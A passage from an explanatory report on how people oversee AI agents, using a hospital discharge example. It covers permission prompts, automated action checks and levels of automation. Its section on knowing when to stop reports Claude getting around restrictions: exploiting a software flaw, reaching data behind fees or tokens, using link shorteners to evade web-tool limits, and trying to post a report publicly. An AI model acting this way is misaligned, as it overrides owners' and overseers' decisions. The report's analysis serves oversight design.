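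That is probably part of the explanation, but less flattering explanations would produce similar figures. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Their runs may also be longer, leaving more time to interrupt each turn even if they watch no more closely. Also, not every interruption is oversight. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

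Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80 per cent came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

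In later data, people supervised even fewer steps. In Anthropic's June 2026 study of 400,000 sessions, a single request sometimes set off more than 100 actions. Anthropic found that by August, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Users approved 97 per cent of the prompts that remained, which Anthropic takes as a sign of habit, but they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. People seem to exercise more judgment when asked what the agent should do than when asked about one command in a long series.

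Anthropic responded by handing most of the approvals to another AI system. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" by default, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. An automated check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code), though their teams may already have been busier.

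### Knowing when to stop

The main objection to this model is that it relies on the agent to recognise when a decision isn't its own to make and hand it back. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, and to get approval before acting in 11 per cent. Anthropic treats this as evidence that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

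An agent should stop when it is uncertain, but also when it knows how to get around a restriction and has no right to do so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases of this second kind. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and reached data that its owners had put behind a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and judged the behaviour much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

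The cases show that such behaviour happens, but not how often. They matter to the autonomous-agent model because a restriction is often the only visible sign of somebody else's decision. Suppose the hospital's booking system refuses to give the pneumonia patient a bed that the bed manager has reserved for surgery. An agent that relabels him as a surgical patient gets him the bed and may report that it met its goal, but it has overruled the bed manager without asking her.

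A related weakness is that current models accept most instructions that don't break a fixed safety rule, so a slightly wrong request can pass through a chain of agents without any of them querying it. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a wide "zone of indifference", a term that Tomašev and Yadav trace to the American executive Chester Barnard, who used it in 1938 for the orders that an employee carries out without question. Tomašev and colleagues want agents that can notice when a permitted request is ambiguous, and then challenge it or ask a person.

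Defenders of the model can reply that a hospital can restrict what the agent is able to do instead of relying on its judgment about when to stop. An agent that can read the bed list but not change a patient's category can't relabel the man, however it interprets its goal. Anthropic took a blunt form of this approach after the October cases. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

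The hospital can also require checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person before it does anything irreversible. Claude Code's auto mode combines checkpoints with an automatic check that can block actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

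This reply is strong, but the restriction on Claude's web tool was itself a narrow permission, and Claude got around it through an outside service. Permissions therefore have to cover everything an agent can reach by any route, which is hard to list in advance. Automated checks also let some dangerous commands through. In a test of 1,053 such commands, auto mode blocked 89 per cent, far more than the people who saw the same commands, but it missed 116. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

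Adding checkpoints catches more errors only if people pay attention to them. Tomašev and colleagues would let low-risk work run freely and require a written justification when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, because they expect overseers who receive too many requests to start approving them by rule of thumb. Anthropic also argues against laws requiring a person to approve every action, and thinks the test should be whether people are in a position to step in. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from this argument, but the 97 per cent approval rate supports it.

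The hospital might give the same agent different amounts of freedom at different steps of the pneumonia patient's care. It could let the agent book beds and order blood tests without asking, but require a doctor's signature for drugs. It could also require the agent to hand over the whole decision if the patient lives alone or his estimated risk is close to 5 per cent.

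## Autonomy as a scale: setting a level for each task

A hospital system might book beds without asking, wait for a signature on drug orders and hand difficult cases to staff. Such a system is somewhere between an executor and an autonomous agent. Engineers have long treated those two as the ends of a scale. They call each point a level of automation, and a designer picks one for each task.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

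The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report in which Sheridan and William Verplank reviewed how operators remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale's levels were an attempt to counter the idea, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not.

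Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) reworded the list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table applies their version to the pneumonia patient.

| Level | What the computer does | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Doctor decides alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists ward, home, and home with a nurse's visit |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Drops the ward from the list |
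| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends home with a nurse's visit |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Books the nurse and the transport once the doctor signs |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Sends him home in 15 minutes unless the doctor objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends him home and messages the doctor |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Sends him home; the doctor can look it up |
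| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Sends him home; messages the doctor only if it rates the case as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Sends him home, whatever the doctor thinks |

In the 1978 version, the person at level 1 did everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. This is the executor model. An autonomous agent that reports what it has done works at level 7 and drops to level 5 at a checkpoint.

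The steps on this scale change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the computer does more of the narrowing down, but the doctor still chooses. From level 7 to level 10, the computer has already chosen, and the levels differ mainly in how much the doctor hears about it. The step from 5 to 6 probably matters most on a busy night. If the doctor is with another patient and doesn't answer, the man stays in the hospital at level 5 and goes home at level 6.

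### A separate level for each of four stages

The ten levels mainly describe choosing and acting, but a computer can also collect information and interpret it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages and gave each its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The hospital's system might look like this:

| Stage | What the system does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects the X-ray, blood results and medical record by itself | High |
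| Analysing information | Measures the shadow and estimates the risk | High |
| Selecting a decision | Recommends one option; the doctor chooses | 4 |
| Acting | Books the bed or the transport once the doctor signs | 5 |

The hospital can now change one stage at a time. It could, for instance, set bed booking to level 7 and keep the choice between ward and home at level 4. To pick the levels, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that the designer first ask how each one would affect the performance of the people involved, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

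Several of the eight decision functions have no stage of their own, so the four settings don't show, for example, whether the hospital's senior doctors or the software company chose the 5 per cent limit for sending patients home.

Many experiments have tested how the level of automation affects people, and the National Academies call one common result the "lumberjack effect". More automation improves results while everything works, but it also makes people more dependent on it, so they may cope worse when it fails. This happens partly because organisations automate a task to free people for other work, and those people then stop watching the task. Operators have better situation awareness (a grasp of what is going on) at intermediate levels than under full automation, but generally not enough to make up for having been out of the loop.

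Splitting a stage between a person and a computer can make performance worse, so a designer can't assume that the middle of the scale is a safe compromise. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment in which people controlled a changing simulated task with different amounts of computer help. When the person and the computer generated the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. When the computer selected the option, people had less work and better awareness, but performance improved only slightly.

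Levels can also change while people are working. Researchers call automation "adaptive" if the system sets its own level and "adaptable" if the person sets it. American fighter aircraft have an adaptive system that takes over the controls when the plane is about to hit the ground. According to the National Academies, it has saved several lives. The few studies that compare the two approaches generally favour letting the person choose, although a person who badly needs more automation may be too busy to turn it on.

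### Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. Mitchell and colleagues' five levels depend instead on how much of a program the model controls.

| Level | User's role | How the user controls the agent | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Doctor asks for a summary of the blood results |
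| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares out the tasks, can take any of them over | Doctor takes over the risk estimate halfway through |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over | Agent asks which past patients are comparable, then calculates the risk |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off important actions and removes obstacles | Agent asks the doctor to confirm the discharge |
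| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off | Agent discharges the man; doctor can only shut it down |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that researches a report for its user. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it decides on a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm. The user has a say at both levels, but at level 4 the agent has already framed the options.

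All five levels use the same model, tools and request, to show that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Autonomy here means the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, a simple agent that runs calculations unsupervised in the background all day has much more autonomy than a very capable one that has to consult its user before every action.

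Some support comes from a simulation in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), which scored the autonomy of AI agents managing companies in a beer supply chain. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. Higher autonomy helped companies far from the final customer and harmed those close to the customer. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy and capability are independent, but a single game can't establish that, and a company's costs depend on much besides its agent's capability.

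Their objection to fixed levels is more persuasive. Assigning an agent to one of five classes takes subjective judgment, and an agent can drift between classes after launch, so they prefer a continuous score for each task. They also separate autonomy from authority, which covers the decisions an agent is permitted to make. For example, an agent may have permission to discharge patients but still ask a doctor every time.

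Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given setting. The developer would have to show that the agent never exceeds that level, and get a new certificate after adding a tool. They recognise that an agent's level alone doesn't determine how dangerous it is. If an agent at level 4 needs only a quick approval to do what another does alone at level 5, the risks are similar.

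The test they suggest for measuring autonomy can conflict with their own definition. An evaluator has the agent try a set of tasks alone, then gives it more and more help until it succeeds. An agent that succeeds alone is rated level 5. But a capable agent designed to consult a doctor at every turn might also succeed alone, and would then be rated level 5 even though its design makes it level 3. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but a hospital also has to know whether the agent will stop and ask when it doesn't need help.

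### Levels for each function in medicine and science

Two frameworks from 2026 divide authority more finely. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, want every claim about what a clinical AI system can do to come with a declaration of its authority. They allow three kinds:

- Monitoring: the system observes a clinician's reasoning and gives feedback, without directly influencing the current decision.
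- Augmentation: the clinician does the reasoning and treats the system's output as one input among others.
- Automation: the system replaces the clinician's thinking at that step, and people check afterwards.

Safavi-Naini and colleagues' main example is a patient with an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder who wears a recording patch. One agent collects the signal and extracts its main features when the rhythm looks abnormal. Both tasks are set to automation. A second agent proposes how urgent the problem is, a task set to augmentation because the clinician uses the agent's answer in their own reasoning. Routine alerts may go out automatically while the system asks the patient about symptoms and missed medication, but it sends an ambulance only after the clinician confirms. No single level could describe this system, and Safavi-Naini and colleagues say that authority belongs to each claimed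 ability rather than to the whole system.

They would decide between augmentation and automation partly by asking whether the knowledge involved can be written down, whether a mistake can be undone and whether the task depends on a human relationship. Measuring the shadow on an X-ray could then be automated more readily than talking with the pneumonia patient about how he would manage at home.

A full declaration also specifies the condition, the phase of care, the setting, the profession, the task, whose reasoning the system engages and at which step. The classifications that Safavi-Naini and colleagues use give about 800 million clinical situations and 84 ways for an AI system to take part in each. They argue that good results in one combination provide little evidence about any other. Hospitals could hardly approve anything if they required separate evidence for every combination, so they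 will have to group similar ones, and deciding what counts as similar takes judgment too.

The declaration can also fail to match what happens on the ward. Safavi-Naini and colleagues warn that a screen's design, or how it presents the system's confidence, can change how much authority users give the output. If the hospital declares its risk estimate to be augmentation but the screen shows "discharge" in green above a single button, doctors may come to treat the estimate as automation.

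For AI-assisted research, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) separately records the activity, the actor who performs it and the authority to act on the result. Developers often give research agents job titles such as planner, critic or analyst, which don't specify what the agents may decide. A critic agent might find a serious flaw in an experiment but have no authority to stop it. In an ordinary laboratory, the principal investigator is the person in charge. In a system called the Virtual Lab, an agent with that title directs the other agents' discussions, but a human researcher sets the objective and can redirect the work.

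Zheng and colleagues propose listing who may propose, approve, redirect or stop each step. They also think only an authorised person should be able to change this list. For example, if a software update would move the pneumonia system from level 5 to level 6, someone at the hospital with that authority should have to agree first.

Even a complete list of rights may not show who influences a decision. In another research system, Co-Scientist, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist selects which ones to test in the laboratory. The scientist has the formal authority, but the ranking can influence her choice. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap between authority and influence. They have not yet tested their framework in real research, and they expect its reviews and records to take time and computing power.

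### The dispute over levels

Some researchers think designers should give up levels. In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating how to define them. That report prompted a broader critique, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013). According to the University of Colorado's summary, the myths include the beliefs that autonomy has only one dimension, that it comes in clearly separated levels, and that more autonomous machines are simple substitutes for people.

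The complaint about dimensions rests on a distinction between self-sufficiency (being able to manage without help) and self-directedness (being free to do so). One hospital agent might handle discharges very well but not be allowed to make them, while another is allowed to but does it badly. A single scale could put both in the middle, although the second is far more dangerous. Feng and colleagues largely meet this objection by separating autonomy from capability while keeping the levels.

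The complaint about substitution is more fundamental, and Dekker and Woods had already made it about lists of human and machine strengths. Raising the level creates new work for the doctor, but a scale makes it look as if part of her work moves to the machine and the rest stays the same. If the hospital goes from level 4 to level 6, she has to watch a queue of pending discharges, guess which ones deserve a closer look and open them before the 15 minutes run out. The definition of level 6 doesn't include this work or the time it takes.

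Kaber and Endsley replied in separate articles in 2018. They pointed out that levels can change over time and that designers have to divide control somehow. They also argued that levels give a precise meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous" and let researchers test how automation affects awareness, workload and performance, and connect the results to theories of cognition. The National Academies consider the criticisms refuted, but Endsley chaired the committee that wrote their report.

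The scales are useful for research because the experiments show that the choice of level affects people, so it is too strong to call them refuted. But the experiments don't show that a designer can predict from a level what new work it will create, and Endsley and Kaber's own finding on joint option generation supports the critics on this point. Parasuraman and colleagues had already written in 2000 that automation changes human activity and doesn't merely replace it. The critics' complaint therefore applies better to designers who treat the scale as design instructions than to the people who devised it, and Sheridan has said that the levels in the 1978 paper were never intended as design guidance.

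A hospital that refuses to name a level will still have chosen one. The software has to do something when the doctor doesn't answer.

### Automation and human control on two axes

On the ten-level scale, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman rejects that trade-off, so his grid puts automation and human control on separate axes. A mousetrap has little of either. A piano has little automation and gives the player much control, while an airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control. A phone camera is high on both, because the software sets the focus and exposure while the photographer frames the picture, adjusts the settings and decides when to shoot.

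Automation and human control trade off when there is one choice to make at one moment, because either the doctor or the system makes the final choice about whether the man goes home. High automation and high control can still coexist because the decision has parts besides that final choice, and because the doctor can direct work that the system carries out. Shneiderman's grid has no units, so it can't measure how much control she has. It is more useful for reminding designers that they can add controls without removing automation.

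How hard people have to think is a separate question. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) studied more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that American volunteers had with ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025. They classified what users wanted and how much decision authority each kind of request gave the AI system, from informing the user to shaping a judgment to acting. As signs of difficulty, they counted conversations in which users repeated a request or said they didn't understand an answer.

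Users' difficulty did not rise steadily with the authority they gave the system. Users keep the decision both when they look up a simple fact and when they learn about a subject. Yet in the conversations about money, the odds that a user would ask for clarification after a confusing answer were 25 per cent lower for requests for simple facts and about 2.6 times as high for requests to learn. The odds of repeating a request were about twice as high for complex research. Requests for the system to carry out a task, which hand over the most authority, showed no clear difference.

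The health conversations fit this pattern less well. Learning raised the odds of clarification by about 30 per cent but had no effect on repeated requests, while asking the system to carry something out more than doubled the odds of a repeat. Such requests were rare in both subjects, so the evidence is weakest for the most autonomous uses. Repetition is also only an indirect sign of mental effort, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Some users may give up when confused instead of asking again, and others may understand an answer but ask again in the hope of a better one.

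Still, the contrast between looking up a fact and learning a subject makes sense, since someone who keeps the decision may have to understand a lot of unfamiliar material to make it. If the hospital moves discharges from level 7 down to level 4, the doctor gets back the right to choose, but she has to understand twenty risk estimates a night to do so.

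## Shared cognition: people and AI as one thinking system

The executor, autonomous agent and scale-of-automation models all divide a decision into functions and assign each one to a person or a machine. Some researchers instead treat the person and the machine as one thinking system. Suppose the doctor finds out that the man lives alone, and the AI system then redoes its estimate using the 60 past patients who also lived alone. She couldn't have searched the records in the four minutes she has for him, and nothing had prompted the system to look at households until she mentioned his. On this view, the pair worked out the 12 per cent estimate together, so there is little point in asking which of them did it.

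### A crew that computes its position

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats a ship's navigation team as a single "cognitive and computational system". Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist, had boarded a US Navy ship in November 1980 to study its engine crew, but as he watched from the bridge on the way into Seattle, the navigation team interested him more.

Near land, the team marks the ship's position on a chart every few minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight landmarks on the shore and read their compass bearings. They report these by intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship is where the lines meet. Each bearing starts as a direction in a sighting device and becomes a spoken number, a log entry and then a pencil line, and no member of the team does the whole calculation.

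Hutchins concludes that a group can have cognitive abilities that nobody could predict from its members, because those abilities depend on how the group is organised. His computer simulations of communicating groups also showed that more communication is not always better. In the hospital, a doctor who sees the system's estimate before she has examined the man may simply come to agree with it, so the pair loses an independent second opinion.

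This approach is called distributed cognition. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh draw the boundary of a cognitive process around the parts that work together, wherever those parts are. They explain that a process isn't cognitive merely because it happens in a brain. Their units of analysis have included a ship's bridge and an airline cockpit.

Hutchins also describes the sailors' ranks, since rank affects who talks to whom. The navy had already settled who was in command, so he could study how the crew thinks without asking who should decide. A doctor and an AI system, by contrast, have no ranks relative to each other until the hospital assigns them.

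Starting in the early 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed a similar idea for engineers. They studied people and machines that control something together, such as a power station, and called the combination a joint cognitive system. They focused on whether the combination keeps control, which doesn't depend only on how well each part performs. For instance, an accurate alarm may make it harder to keep control if it sounds along with forty others. Dekker and Woods's criticism of lists of human and machine strengths belongs to this tradition.

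*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) reduces the idea for designers to two properties that any joint system needs from the start. Observability means people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means they can easily redirect it when they see a need.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers ask whether a single person's thinking can include things outside the head. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's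 thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

They then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street as well. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was there even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. They name four features that make the notebook part of his mind:

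- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary but consider the other three crucial. The pneumonia doctor may well meet the first two, since she consults the AI system about every patient and its estimate is always on her screen. She doesn't meet the fourth because the system, unlike a notebook, produces a figure that she has never seen before.

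Whether the third condition holds depends on her. If she accepts every estimate as she would accept a memory, there is a fair case that the system is part of her mind, and that case weakens the more carefully she checks. Clark and Chalmers are describing what a mind includes, not advising anyone to trust a machine, but their own example shows the danger of trusting without checking. They imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and he can't tell from the notebook that the address is wrong.

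### What joint work requires

Research on teamwork keeps the partners separate but asks what each owes the other. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start with people and find four requirements:

- **Basic Compact:** an agreement, often unspoken, to work towards shared goals and to signal before dropping out.
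- **Mutual predictability:** each can foresee the others' actions well enough to plan their own.
- **Mutual directability:** each can change what the others do when conditions or priorities change.
- **Common ground:** they share the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, and repair them when they diverge.

Keeping common ground takes effort even between people. In an army exercise that Klein and colleagues watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure.

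Their ten challenges turn these requirements into demands on machines. For example, a machine should reveal its intentions, negotiate goals, and signal when it is close to its limits. An autopilot can compensate for ice on one wing so smoothly that the crew learns of the trouble only when the autopilot can no longer cope. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound too early or too late. The demands also conflict, because a machine that adapts to its user becomes harder for the user to predict.

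Klein and colleagues expected that agents might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, with a literal-minded grasp of language. AI systems now understand language better than that, but they can still break the compact. The hospital agent that relabels the man as a surgical patient to get him a bed may understand the bed manager's rule well, yet it has abandoned their joint work without telling her.

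*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives engineers a method for building teams of people and robots. It starts from interdependence, the relationships through which partners manage what they need from each other. Some needs are "hard", as when a robot can't lift a load alone. Others are "soft", as when the robot could manage alone but a warning or a progress report would help.

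Meeting one need can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find a safe path also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Dekker and Woods accused designers of overlooking this kind of new work, and Johnson and colleagues focus on it.

They require every partner, human or machine, to be observable, predictable and directable. Observability means that each partner shows its own state and interprets the others' signals. Predictability means that each acts predictably and takes the others' likely actions into account. Directability means that each directs the others and accepts direction. Directing includes warnings and suggestions as well as orders, so the system directs the doctor when it reports that the man's oxygen level is falling and she turns back at the door in response.

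To apply the method, a designer lists each step in a table, along with who could perform it and who could help. The AI system might estimate the risk while the doctor adds information missing from the records, or the doctor might estimate the risk while the system looks for similar patients. The table uses colours to show how capable each partner is but has no column for who decides.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with their results in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, where 26 teams from eight countries competed in three tasks. The contest compared whole teams, so it can't show how much any one design method contributed.

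### Thought partners and a shared record

In 2024, Katherine Collins and colleagues proposed AI systems that act as "thought partners". *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) summarises a thought partner as a system that builds a model of the world and another of the person it is working with, and updates both as they work together. The proposal draws on Bayesian accounts of reasoning, in which new evidence changes the probability of a belief. For example, if the doctor asks who will look after the man at home, a thought partner might infer that she doubts the estimate on that point, and offer the comparison with patients who lived alone before she asks for it.

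An AI system's model of a doctor helps her only if she can see and correct it. In *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, Wang and Lu (2025) propose keeping the shared understanding in a record that both the person and the AI can inspect and edit. The record has five parts: the problem as they currently see it, the order of the work, the individual operations, the shared materials, and reflection on whether to change course.

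For the pneumonia patient, the record might show the goal, the risk limit and the comparison group. The doctor could change the group, and the system would redo whatever depended on it. Either partner may also revise the goal, so the record is more than the executor model's list of steps.

Wang and Lu give an invented example in which a product strategist called Mei asks a system to find conflicts between her company's plans and its targets. The system lists delayed hiring and unclear team ownership as two separate problems. Mei sees that they have the same cause, so she merges them and renames the result a coordination problem. The system then reorders the remaining work to match. Later she adds a rule that proposals need support from several sources unless someone marks them as urgent.

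In a later version of the paper, Wang and Lu call the first kind of change "reframing" and the second "reorganization". They also admit that keeping such a record takes effort that some tasks don't justify, and that too much structure early on can bias how people frame a problem. Their complaint that users can't reshape an agent's plan is somewhat dated, since Claude Code's users see its plans and often reject them.

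Neither version has a rule for settling disagreements between the person and the system. In the example, Mei makes every important judgment and the system never objects. The 2025 version lists handovers of control and human overrides as problems for future design, and the later version says only that differing interpretations may take extra effort to detect and resolve. If the hospital's system changed "a safe recovery" to "a free bed by morning", the record would show the change. The doctor could change it back, but the system could then change it again.

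### AI as part of the self

Gutoreva and colleagues go furthest in treating the person and AI as one system. In their view, AI is becoming a working part of an individual's own attention, reasoning and self-control. They reject the idea of AI as a tool because they think AI reshapes its user's reasoning in a way a tool doesn't. They also reject the idea of AI as a social agent, including the thought partner, because it still assumes two separate minds. On this view, safety has to come from "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI system continually shape and limit each other's thinking, rather than from constraining an external machine.

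Part of their case rests on System 0, an idea that Massimo Chiriatti and colleagues proposed. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 0 is the work AI does before either begins, by selecting and arranging what a person will see. Suppose the hospital's system sorts the doctor's twenty patients by risk and puts the man with pneumonia last. She may reason carefully about every patient she reaches, but not reach him and so never consider whether he lives alone.

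Software can clearly select what people see, as the form with six fields did. It is much less clear whether this selection is a separate mode of human thinking, and Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that System 0 does not yet have direct empirical support.

They do assign some of the work. People keep responsibility for goals, moral judgments, interpreting the context and decisions that depend on values. AI systems contribute pattern recognition, calculations of probability, rapid combination of information and the exploration of alternatives. With this division and the teamwork requirements, the hospital table looks like this:

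| Decision function | How the pair shares the thinking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Doctor brings the patient's wishes; AI system points out conflicts with other aims | People |
| Framing the options | Either adds options or questions the list | Blank |
| Setting the criteria | AI system shows how past patients fared at different limits; senior doctors weigh the risks | People |
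| Analysing evidence | AI system estimates the risk; doctor adds that he lives alone | Blank: nobody says when there is enough |
| Choosing | They compare ward, home, and home with a nurse's visit | People, if the choice depends on values |
| Acting | Nurse, doctor and AI system keep one another informed | Blank, though people can limit what the system does |
| Monitoring and stopping | Each watches the patient and the other | People can redirect the system; blank if it disputes the need |
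| Answering for the result | Shared record shows who changed what | People, but not which people |

Even the filled entries are uncertain. Gutoreva and colleagues have people set the goals, whereas Wang and Lu let either the person or the AI redefine them. Almost any discharge decision also depends on values, since someone has to weigh the man's wish to go home against the risk. The entry for choosing could therefore cover every case or only the unusual ones.

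Critics worry most about the last row. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), argue that AI can't share an intention with anybody. They rely on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people act intentionally when they know what they are doing and why, without having to observe themselves. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but he can defer to someone who knows it and understands what the crew is doing together. But an artist who lets an AI tool shade part of a drawing can say only that the tool did it that way. Zhang and Varshney conclude that people should keep authority in the relationship.

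Their argument assumes, with little proof, that AI systems have no consciousness and could never share in human understanding. Gutoreva and colleagues avoid the issue by studying only how AI functions in human thinking. That is enough to describe the system's influence on the doctor, but it doesn't help the man's family, who want to know why he went home and need a person who can give the reasons.

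### Checking a partner from the inside

A doctor who supervises a separate machine can compare its output with her own judgment. If the machine is part of how she thinks, it has already helped form that judgment, so it is unclear how she could check its output independently. Gutoreva and colleagues make a similar point against Parasuraman and colleagues' approach to automation. They argue that good design can't preserve human supervision once the machine has begun to change the strategies people use to supervise. But the same problem would affect a person who has to help regulate the human-machine pair.

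Ordinary memory suggests a solution. Inga's memory is part of her mind, yet she can check it by looking at a map. One part of a thinking system can check another as long as they don't share a source of error. The navigation team does this every few minutes. Two bearings are enough to fix a position, and if the sailors take a third, its line should pass close to the same point. When it doesn't, the plotter can see that something is wrong without repeating the sightings.

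The doctor's equivalent of a third bearing is evidence that the AI system didn't supply, such as her own examination or what the man tells her about his home. She also needs a standard of her own. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) includes such a standard by describing the person and the machine as two connected control loops. Each loop compares incoming information with a reference, as a thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting, and acts on the difference. The doctor's reference includes her priorities and expectations, and the machine's is its algorithm.

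The two references can differ but shouldn't contradict each other. If the doctor wants the man safe and the algorithm rewards short stays, she has grounds to object to its recommendation even though they have shared all the analysis. Schrills and Franke suggest that a user who notices such a conflict could adjust the algorithm. They present their model as a conceptual framework that still needs testing, and their definition of agreement doesn't specify which side should give way.

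Gutoreva and colleagues rely on mutual constraint and explicit boundaries. They want AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty, draw on diverse sources, show where information came from and prompt users to verify it when the stakes are high. In the pneumonia case, the system would have to show both the 4 per cent and the 12 per cent, explain which patients each figure was based on, and ask the doctor to check before sending the man home.

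These boundaries would help her, but they look much like the external constraints that the paper considers inadequate. They are also incomplete. The abstract promises design principles for engineers and governance bodies, but no section sets them out. The paper also doesn't explain who decides that the stakes are high. If the AI system does, the doctor's check depends on the judgment it is supposed to test.

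Measuring mutual constraint is difficult as well. One measure that Gutoreva and colleagues suggest is the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI system's, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the hospital admits half its patients, and the doctor and the system agree about every one of them. Before anyone knows the system's recommendation, the uncertainty about the doctor's decision is one bit, the amount in a coin toss. Afterwards it is zero:

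I(doctor; system) = H(doctor) − H(doctor | system) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

H stands for uncertainty, which is at most one bit for a choice between two options. The result is the same whether she copies the system, always does the opposite of what it recommends, or does what she would have done anyway and the system has learned to predict it. Mutual information measures how closely two sets of decisions are connected, but not whether she is following the system or it is predicting her.

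They also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the AI system's under matched conditions. This is closer to what the hospital needs, but a doctor who overruled the system at random would appear very independent. The hospital would have to include cases where it already knew the system was wrong and see whether she caught the errors.

Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that how to measure co-regulation remains an open problem. A hospital that adopted the framework now would still have to write its own rule for disagreements. On a ship, by contrast, when the three lines don't meet, an officer can order another round of sightings or slow the engines.

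## Shared cognition under human control: conditions and legal duties

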